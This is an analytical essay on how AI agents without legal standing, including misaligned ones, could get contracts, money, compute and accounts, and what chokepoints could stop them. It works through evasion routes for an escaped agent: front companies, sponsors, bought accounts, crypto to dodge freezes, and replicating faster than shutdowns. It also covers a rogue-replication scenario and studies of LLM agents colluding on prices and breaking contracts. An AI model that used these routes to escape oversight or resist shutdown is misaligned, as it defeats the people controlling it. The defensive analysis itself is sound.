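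## Agreements and credit for AI agents without legal standing

The wholesaler and the extortionist who use AI agents can still own a house, hold a bank account and sue a landlord. An AI agent might also act for itself. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and users didn't intend, might need its own computers and money. It would have to get them from people or programs that had some reason to trust it.

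### What the law lets an agent do

The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that an AI agent therefore can't make an enforceable contract, so anyone who deals with it can take what it offers and refuse to pay. Its owner can seize whatever it earns, forbid it to trade, and delete it if it disobeys. If the agent takes its partners' money and disappears, they can't sue it.

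Most AI agents act for somebody who has the legal standing they lack. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a start-up founder who uses agents instead of staff. The agents may need to buy market data, license a patent or sue a supplier who delivers nothing, and the founder can do these things for them. It is harder to hold the founder liable for everything the agents do on their own, but owners can't simply blame their software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

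An agent with nobody behind it has fewer legal powers than a smuggler.

| | Smuggler | AI agent acting for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful contracts | Can enforce them in court | Can't enforce them |
| Illegal deals | Can't enforce them | Can't enforce them |
| Property | Owns it, though the state may confiscate it | Owns nothing |
| Debts | Creditors can sue him | Nobody can sue it |
| Punishment | Fines or prison | Shutdown, deletion or retraining |
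| Informing on others | Can earn a lighter sentence | Has no sentence to reduce |

A smuggler can't go to court over a smuggling deal, but he can still enforce his legal contracts. An AI agent without legal standing has no legal recourse when a seller fails to deliver, whether it is buying a month of computer time or stolen passwords.

An AI agent that cannot be sued is at a disadvantage in making agreements. Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise. Few people will lend to a borrower whom no court can make repay. Sellers will want the agent to pay in advance, and it then has to take the risk that they deliver nothing.

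### Money held by a program

A smart contract could remove some of that risk by holding the agent's payment in escrow. The contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so normally nobody can alter the program or reverse a payment. Marino and Juels (2026) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that such contracts would help agents find criminal suppliers, who distrust their customers and can't take them to court.

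Cryptocurrency also gives an agent something close to property, because whoever knows a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. An agent called Terminal of Truths held a joke currency, $GOAT, in its wallet and promoted it online, and its holdings rose above $1 million. But anyone who controls an agent's computer may be able to copy the key and take the money, and the agent couldn't sue to get it back.

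A smart contract can't inspect a mechanic's repair or a parcel of drugs. It can easily check that a file matches a fingerprint the two sides agreed on in advance, but otherwise it needs an "oracle", a source that reports outside facts to the blockchain. If the oracle is a person who inspects the work, the agent has hired someone like Peppe, the Sicilian enforcer, and needs a reason to think the inspector won't take bribes.

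Deposits don't solve this problem. Suppose an agent hires someone to write a security report for $100. The agent locks up $200 in a program, and the writer locks up $100. If both approve the report, the agent gets $100 back and the writer gets $200. Otherwise the program keeps all the money for good. If the writer sends a report worth only $20, the agent loses $80 by approving it and $180 by refusing, so it approves. A writer who foresees this has little reason to do better work.

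Smart contracts are even less useful for credit. A program can lend against cryptocurrency that the borrower locks up, but the deposit has to be worth more than the loan because nobody can pursue the borrower for any shortfall. An agent that locks up $1,500 to borrow $1,000 has less to spend than before. A lender could instead take a share of the agent's income as it passes through a smart contract, but the agent could tell its customers to pay into a different wallet.

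### Deals between copies

Copies of the same model might be able to trust each other without any of this. In Salib and Goldstein's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two honest traders get 3 each, two cheats get 1 each, and a lone cheat gets 5 while his victim gets nothing. But two identical programs with identical inputs should make the same choice, so either both are honest and get 3 each or both cheat and get 1 each.

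Let *p* be the chance that the other agent makes the same choice. Honesty then brings an average of 3*p*, and cheating brings *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Honesty brings more if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Some decision theorists object that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so an agent still earns more by cheating.

Copies of the same model don't always make the same choice, either. Grok 4 split evenly in Rivasseau's bank test, and two agents that each independently obey half the time will match only half the time. Other models in the test were more consistent, but they all began with the same instructions, so a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, which have different instructions, may match less often.

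An agent also can't easily prove that it is a copy. Any program can claim to be a particular model, and if the other side tests it with a question, it can pass the question to the real model and repeat the answer. Some chips have a protected area that can sign a statement of exactly which program is running there, and Marino and Juels describe a project that runs agents in such areas. The statement could cover an agent's instructions as well as its model, but both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

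Without that proof, sharing a model means little. The police can download a public model too, and instruct their copy to collect evidence.

### A name that lasts

An agent that can't prove what it is can try to build a reputation by signing every deal with the same cryptographic key. A proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain would also list agents in public registries so that strangers could look them up. But the reputation is tied to the key, so the agent's operator could switch to a different model and keep the reputation, or a thief could use the key to cheat people who trust it.

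A long record also helps anyone trying to find the agent, because most blockchains show the amount of every payment and the addresses that sent and received it. Suppose each deal has a 1 percent chance of revealing where the agent runs. After ten deals, the agent has hardly any reputation and a 10 percent chance of having been exposed. After a hundred, its reputation is more useful, but the chance of exposure has risen to 63 percent. The agent could hide its past by starting again with a new key, but it would lose its reputation, as cybercriminals do when they change nicknames.

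### How agents behave when they trade

Experiments suggest that current agents don't reliably keep their promises. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents negotiated contracts in ordinary language and were then supposed to carry them out. They negotiated worse than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions, and they broke contracts when it was convenient. The researchers concluded that agents would probably need real institutions to make them keep their contracts.

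*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let agents write their own contracts, ranging from plain language to program code. The agents performed poorly when the two sides were in unequal positions, although some economists expect AI agents to cut transaction costs dramatically.

Agents also sometimes accept bad deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), five models bought from and sold to one another. When a sale could benefit both sides, each model accepted a losing price less than 1 percent of the time. Sellers did so more often when no price could suit both sides, accepting a loss in 5 percent of such cases when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer. In Anthropic's Project Vend, a 2025 trial in which Claude ran a small shop, customers talked Claude into discounts and the shop lost money.

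Agents seem better at keeping prices high together, even when nobody has proposed it. Fish and colleagues found that language models setting prices for rival firms charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that earlier pricing programs could do this too, but that they often needed long training and rivals could exploit them.

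This kind of collusion works best between similar agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that matched agents kept prices 22 percent above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10 percent when the agents put different weights on the future, and to 7 percent when some had better data than others. Adding sellers also weakened collusion, but differences in model size did not.

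High prices don't prove that the agents have an agreement. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that in a real cartel, the other members would answer a price cut with cuts of their own, making undercutting unprofitable. Agents that charge high prices may instead have misread their market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), language models run four competing firms and can't communicate. Each sees the last 20 periods' prices and its own sales and profits, but not how demand depends on price. A model might keep its price high only because it hasn't discovered that a cut would raise its profit.

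Penalties change how agents behave. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents colluded less when they would lose a deposit if caught. In another experiment, telling agents not to collude was unreliable, but a rule that the researchers enforced worked.

### Rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein propose that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue over damage. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that companies and nation-states already have these rights. They mainly want to prevent a violent conflict between people and AI, but their idea that lawful trade should be more profitable than taking things by force also applies to crime.

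In their model, people and a misaligned AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. The threat of punishment doesn't deter the AI, because it already expects people to shut it down.

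A right not to be deleted might not help either, because whatever the AI gains from it, people lose. If a lone attacker got 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of that to make it obey, and would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone.

Contracts create new value. If each side earns 3 from every small trade, then after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. Courts can enforce small trades, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy the courts.

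Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the AI is extremely patient. By the wholesaler's formula, endless trading is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 needed to deter an attack only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994. If there is a 0.1 percent chance before each trade that the relationship will end, all future trading is worth only 3,000, and attacking is worth more. These numbers are illustrative, and bigger trades would reduce the patience required. A law against destroying the AI would also help, if the AI expected that law to last.

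Another objection is that people may eventually have nothing to sell that an AI needs. Salib and Goldstein reply with the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she is better off paying an accountant $300 because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might hire people to look after its servers. They concede that an AI short of energy might not hire people, because people need energy too.

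Rights would also let an AI accumulate money, which it could spend on weapons or on improving itself until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as reporting how it uses its computers and not increasing its capabilities without human oversight. They would also deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely. A system that owned property would have something to lose, so courts could fine it or bar it from certain trades.

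Contracts don't guarantee peace even in Salib and Goldstein's model, because each side still does best to attack if it expects the other to. They want to grant AI systems rights early, before the systems are dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate. They accept that rights might be hard to withdraw, but expect that people would unite to withdraw them after a serious attack.

The history of crime also gives reason to doubt that legal rights would reduce crime by AI systems. Smugglers and bookmakers can already make contracts, own property and sue, yet they choose crime. Legal standing also helped Volkswagen and Wells Fargo break the law on a scale that few smugglers could match. A dishonest AI with the same rights could borrow money and hire staff openly. Rights would probably reduce crime by AI systems only if honest work paid them well and the authorities were likely to catch them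 cheating.

### A responsible person for every agent

Other proposals keep AI systems as property but make somebody responsible for each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering agents as legal objects tied to one or more identified people or companies. Software would check an agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as it worked, and the responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority. Organisations would deal only with registered agents.

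A register of who is legally responsible for each agent would tell a partner whom to sue. Existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but Blycha and colleagues argue that they can't show who is legally responsible for it. The authorities can sometimes find out without a register. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. But OpenAI was easy to identify because it was running those agents on its own systems.

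It is unsettled whether the person behind an agent should be liable even if he took proper care. Blycha and colleagues warn that such strict liability would discourage people from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk.

Registration would leave a misaligned agent with fewer lawful options than Salib and Goldstein's proposal would. The agent would have no responsible person to name, so honest businesses would turn it away. It might pay someone to act as that person, much as cocaine traffickers pay the owners of import companies. Whoever accepted would be liable for what the agent did and would know enough to inform on it. They could also keep any money that passed through their accounts, because the agent couldn't sue them.

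## Lawful services that an autonomous AI operation would still need

An AI agent that no person or company is responsible for would still need to run on computers that somebody else owns. The owner can refuse its money or switch it off. A lawful service like this is a chokepoint if an illegal operation needs it, only a few companies provide it, and those companies can refuse to serve the operation. A chokepoint works best when the operation would need a lot of time or money to replace a provider that refuses.

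### Three banks behind the spam

The classic evidence comes from a 2011 study in which computer scientists followed links in spam advertising drugs, pirated software and fake watches, and placed orders to find out which companies each sale depended on. The sellers could easily replace most of these companies, since a new web address cost about a dollar and thousands of firms could host a website, but they couldn't easily replace their banks. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled the payments for 95 percent of the goods. It also warned that closing those banks wouldn't end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

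In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explained why online pharmacies found it hard to replace a bank. A bank that accepts card payments for a merchant has to refund the customers if the merchant disappears, so many banks refused online pharmacies. Those that accepted them commonly held back 10 percent of a pharmacy's revenue for three to six months. A pharmacy that took $1 million a month could therefore have $600,000 held by its bank, and might lose it all if the bank closed its account.

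In 2011 Visa tightened its rules, and makers of genuine drugs and software began to use them by ordering from illegal sites, finding out which bank was behind each one, and complaining to the card companies. McCoy and colleagues placed their own orders with 40 sellers over the same period, so they could see how the sellers responded.

When a seller stopped using a payment account that nobody had complained about, its next order went through the same bank 36 percent of the time. After a complaint, that figure was only about 10 percent, and 69 percent of sellers moved to another bank. But no later order succeeded in 21 percent of cases after a complaint, compared with 18 percent without one, so most complaints made sellers change banks without putting them out of business.

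Complaints worked better against counterfeit software than against pharmacies. No later order succeeded after 6 of the 16 complaints about software accounts, compared with 4 of the 32 about pharmacies. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages are consistent with this difference. One software maker had complained about all the sellers and then about each new account they opened, so banks had little reason to take the sellers on. Members of a Russian-language forum soon wrote that every software programme had closed, though at least two had survived by dropping the complaining company's products. Drug makers pursued the pharmacies less thoroughly, and the pharmacies had more money to spend on new accounts.

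The pharmacies that survived faced other difficulties. One began asking new customers for photo identification to keep out test buyers, and a spammer who worked for it said only about 10 percent of his orders were going through. Others disguised their payments, and a software seller ran its sales through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Some sellers tried Bitcoin, without success.

Booters are services that knock websites offline for a fee. In *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, Park (2016) similarly concluded that cutting off their payment accounts limited what they could do and made it riskier for them to accept money.

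Bitcoin didn't work for the pill sellers, probably because their customers could buy elsewhere with a card. Ransomware victims don't have that choice. An AI operation that made its money from extortion would therefore not need the banks that spammers relied on, though it would still need somewhere to spend the money.

### Computers and a model

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the term for an AI system that earns its own running costs and keeps itself running without a human sponsor. Such an agent would consist of a model and an ordinary program that passes instructions to the model and carries out the model's commands. The program can run on any cheap rented server. In 2011, hosting companies that ignored complaints charged as little as $30 a month, so denying the agent hosting is a weak way to stop it. The model needs specialised chips, so the agent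 has to either rent them or buy the model's answers from a company that runs it.

Cloud companies, which rent out chips, can refuse any customer, and the large ones generally ask for a payment card and a phone number. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a general identity check that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect "know your customer" information, as other industries already do. The consultation closed that April. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the government as processing the responses two years later.

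A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop customers from getting round limits on exports of advanced chips by renting the chips remotely in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An agent has no headquarters, and renting eight H100s would use about 1 percent of the limit.

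An agent that a large cloud company turned away could try smaller ones. Qu and colleagues note that some now accept cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a bank account. Criminals also steal computing power by breaking into other people's machines, but they lose it when the owner notices.

The developer of a hosted model can close an agent's account, as Anthropic did with the extortionist. Resellers such as OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one account and accepts cryptocurrency, let customers avoid signing up with the developer, though the developer can still refuse particular requests. An agent could instead use a public model, which is free to download and which nobody can take back. Qu and colleagues cite one, MiniMax M2.5, that its developer says can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week.

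Export rules are not an obstacle either. The November rule abolished the export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This changes little for an agent, because the category covered only unpublished models and BIS had said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it.

An agent that runs on a hosted model can't take the model with it if it leaves its host. It would have to steal the weights or switch to a public model, which would usually be weaker and might not share its aims. For a misaligned agent trying to keep pursuing its own goals, this could be a more serious obstacle than the price of chips.

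### Money that somebody can freeze

An agent can create a cryptocurrency wallet in seconds, because a wallet needs only a pair of cryptographic keys. Marino and Juels argue that nobody can freeze a wallet or halt a payment from it. In their view, governments can intervene mainly at the exchanges and cash machines where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and some exchanges barely check who their customers are.

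If an AI agent can pay for its model and servers in cryptocurrency, it never has to hold ordinary money and may not need an exchange to convert between the two. The x402 payment standard already lets websites charge agents for each request.

x402 payments use stablecoins, which are tokens that a company promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually a dollar. Marino and Juels are right that nobody can freeze bitcoin in a wallet, but the main stablecoins work differently. Tether and Circle, the two largest issuers, can block any address from moving their tokens. In November 2023 Tether froze about $225 million of them during an American investigation into scams run from Southeast Asia.

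An agent could limit its losses from a freeze by keeping its savings in bitcoin and buying stablecoins a week at a time. If it spent $168 a week, a freeze would cost it no more than $168. It would pay exchange fees, and its savings would shrink whenever the price of bitcoin fell. The issuer would also have to identify the agent's address, and the agent could open a new one at any time. Freezes are probably much more effective against a market like Xinbi Guarantee, which needs a known address and large deposits, than against an agent with a few hundred dollars.

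### Accounts and people

Many websites won't accept a customer who has only a cryptocurrency wallet. An agent needs an account to sell its work on a freelance platform, and it may need a phone number and an identity document to open one.

Criminals sell ready-made accounts in bulk. Researchers working with Twitter in the early 2010s bought about 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers for roughly $5,000, or about four cents each. They developed a way to recognise accounts from the same source, and Twitter suspended those accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90 percent of the accounts the researchers bought didn't work on delivery. Two weeks later the figure was 50 percent and the price hadn't changed, so a working account cost about eight cents.

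Google (2015) reported more success in raising prices. It studied everything that sellers needed to register Google accounts in bulk, and its countermeasures made the accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive on the black market. That would hurt a spammer who needs thousands of accounts, but an agent might need only ten. Accounts tied to a real person's identity presumably cost much more, because somebody has to lend their name.

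An agent could hire people for physical tasks through a platform such as RentAHuman, but each of them would then know something they could tell the police. The platform can refuse to serve the agent, and each worker can turn down the job, but the agent could then advertise elsewhere.

### Whether an agent can pay its way

Qu and colleagues set out two conditions for an agent to survive without a sponsor. It must earn at least as much as it spends, and it must start new instances of itself faster than other people shut them down. They write the condition on earnings as

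expected revenue ≥ model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

There is little evidence that agents earn enough to cover their running costs. One developer wrote on LinkedIn that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. If the agent had run all week, it would have made $32 at a running cost of one dollar an hour, or lost $136 at two dollars an hour. Some popular agent programs use a great deal of computing power, so the same job can make or lose money depending on which software does it.

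Freelance work pays better but is harder. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which agents attempted real freelance projects such as animation, game development and architectural design. The best agent completed 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard, or one in forty. If each attempt costs $10, that agent would need to earn $400 per successful job to break even. Models have improved a lot since then and the success rate has probably risen. At 25 percent, $40 per job would be enough. This calculation leaves out the bad reviews that clients give when they receive bad work.

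The best-known agent with its own money is Terminal of Truths, a chatbot that became rich by promoting a joke cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues count it as partly self-sovereign, but someone else set up its wallet and put the currency in it, and its wealth came from a rise in the currency's price rather than from customers paying for work. Another project, Spore.fun, lets agents reproduce and compete with one another. Most agents of this kind depend on issuing joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's policy could leave them with no income. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues acknowledged that no fully self-sovereign agent yet existed.

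Some argue that this could change without agents becoming good at everything, because an agent needs only one profitable line of work and may not need to work all the time. That seems right, since a numbers bank that stopped trading for a month would still have to pay its staff and keep its bettors, while an agent could leave a copy of itself on a cheap server and wait for prices to fall.

Crime might also close the gap. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent told only to earn money may discover that spam or phishing pays better than honest work. The agent would then have more money to spend on new instances, but more people would try to shut it down.

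### Starting faster than others can shut it down

Suppose that for every instance running on Monday, three new ones start during the week and providers shut two down. The number of instances then doubles every week, and ten become about 10,000 in ten weeks. If identity checks block half the new starts, only one and a half instances start for every two that stop. The number then halves every week, and a group of ten is gone in about a month.

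| Share of starts that checks block | Starts per instance each week | Ten instances after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | about 10,000 |
| 20% | 2.4 | about 290 |
| 33% | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.5 | none |

On these invented figures, the checks work as soon as they stop more than one start in three. They don't have to be perfect.

The two conditions also affect each other, because new instances cost money. An instance that starts three others a week has to pay $504 for their first week, at $168 each. The blogging agent, with its weekly profit of $32, could afford one new instance about every five weeks, far too few to replace two losses a week. Until agents earn much more than this, money is likely to limit them more than identity checks do. A cloud company could exploit this by asking new customers for a refundable deposit. An honest customer would lose very little, but the blogging agent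 would need almost four months to save $500.

Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out, since copies can spread across many providers and countries. But by their own condition, a lineage of copies eventually dies out if it loses instances faster than it starts them. Their argument holds better where checks are uneven, because one provider that accepts most new customers and ignores complaints could keep a lineage alive even if every other provider refused it.

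The calculation is also based on shutdowns happening independently and at a steady rate, but a detector that recognised one copy of a model might find most of the others on the same day.

### The rogue agents that haven't appeared

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, May 2025) describes a scenario in which agents pass both tests by the middle of 2026. It is a variation on *AI 2027*, an earlier account of very fast AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, somebody publishes a model that can copy itself from one rented computer to another. Some people release it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply. By November 2026 there are about 100,000 rogue agents. About 70 percent exist to earn money, 20 percent wage cyberwarfare, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent try to cause destruction.

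By November 2026 there was no public sign of such a population. A few well-hidden agents might have escaped notice, but 100,000 would be hard to miss. At a dollar an hour each, they would cost about $876 million a year to run, more than Chainalysis's initial count of all ransoms paid in 2025. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July acted outside anyone's control, but they ran on OpenAI's systems at OpenAI's expense, and OpenAI could switch them off.

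Ånestrand may have been too optimistic about agents' earnings, or just early. His account of what cloud companies would do is more persuasive. In the scenario, one provider notices several accounts buying large amounts of computing power with cryptocurrency and realises that an advanced AI is probably behind them. It doesn't report this, because the authorities would confiscate the evidence without paying for it. Instead the provider, or one of its employees, copies the model and sells it. An agent that relies on an unscrupulous host therefore risks being stolen, much as a smuggler who deals with thieves risks losing his goods.

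Governments in the scenario respond early in 2027 by requiring very thorough identity checks, over the objections of providers that profit from rogue customers. The agents get around the checks by hacking, stealing identities, and using payment, persuasion, deception or threats to get help from people and organisations.

### Sponsors and front companies

The simplest way past an identity check is to find a person who can pass it, and that person need not be a criminal. Someone might start an agent, tell it to make money, connect it to his own payment card and stop paying attention. The agent then operates under a verified customer's name for as long as the card works.

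Qu and colleagues expect something like this to come before full independence. A developer could have every copy of an agent pay into a wallet he controls, or let each copy keep what it needs and send him a share of the rest. Either arrangement would earn him money, unlike an agent that keeps everything. Most of the money-making agents in Ånestrand's scenario also pay the people who launched them. If this is right, the first agents to escape control will usually have a beneficiary, and investigators could find him by following the payments. A careless sponsor would also be easy to deal with, since he has little reason to protect the agent and could cancel the card.

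To operate for long, an agent would do better with a company, which can open a bank account, sign contracts and rent computers in bulk. Drug traffickers have already found that companies are cheap to set up as cover. The agent would need somebody to act as the owner on paper, and the US Treasury made this easier in March 2025 by exempting American companies from reporting their owners to it.

The identity rule proposed in 2024 might not have caught such a company. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defined a customer's beneficial owner as an individual who either has substantial control over it or owns at least 25 percent of it, so an agent couldn't be one. If a man held all the shares while an agent made every decision, the cloud company could name only him as the owner, and he could prove his identity with a genuine passport.

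The November 2026 rule goes further for the customers it covers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers must consider a customer's parent company and clients, and that the law presumes a supplier knows of a forbidden use if the data centre won't answer its questions. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), being aware that a forbidden use is highly probable counts as knowing about it. Suppliers therefore take a serious risk if they avoid asking.

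A government could extend these duties to companies that front for AI agents, but those companies would be harder to identify, because a company's headquarters is a matter of record and who directs its work isn't. A lawful start-up might also leave nearly everything to agents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that even under the present rule, existing contracts may not entitle suppliers to the information they need about their customers' customers.

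Once an AI agent's front company has passed one customer check, it can start a hundred instances, so these checks no longer slow the agent down. But the provider can also stop all hundred by closing one account. If there were a 10 percent chance of closure each week, the account would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten weeks.

To be safe, the agent would need several companies with different providers, and each would need a person to act as its owner. If each of five owners had a 2 percent chance of exposing the agent in a year, it would have a 90 percent chance of getting through the year, by the earlier exposure formula. But the owners would know a lot about the agent, and if each had a 20 percent chance of exposing it, its chance would fall to 33 percent.
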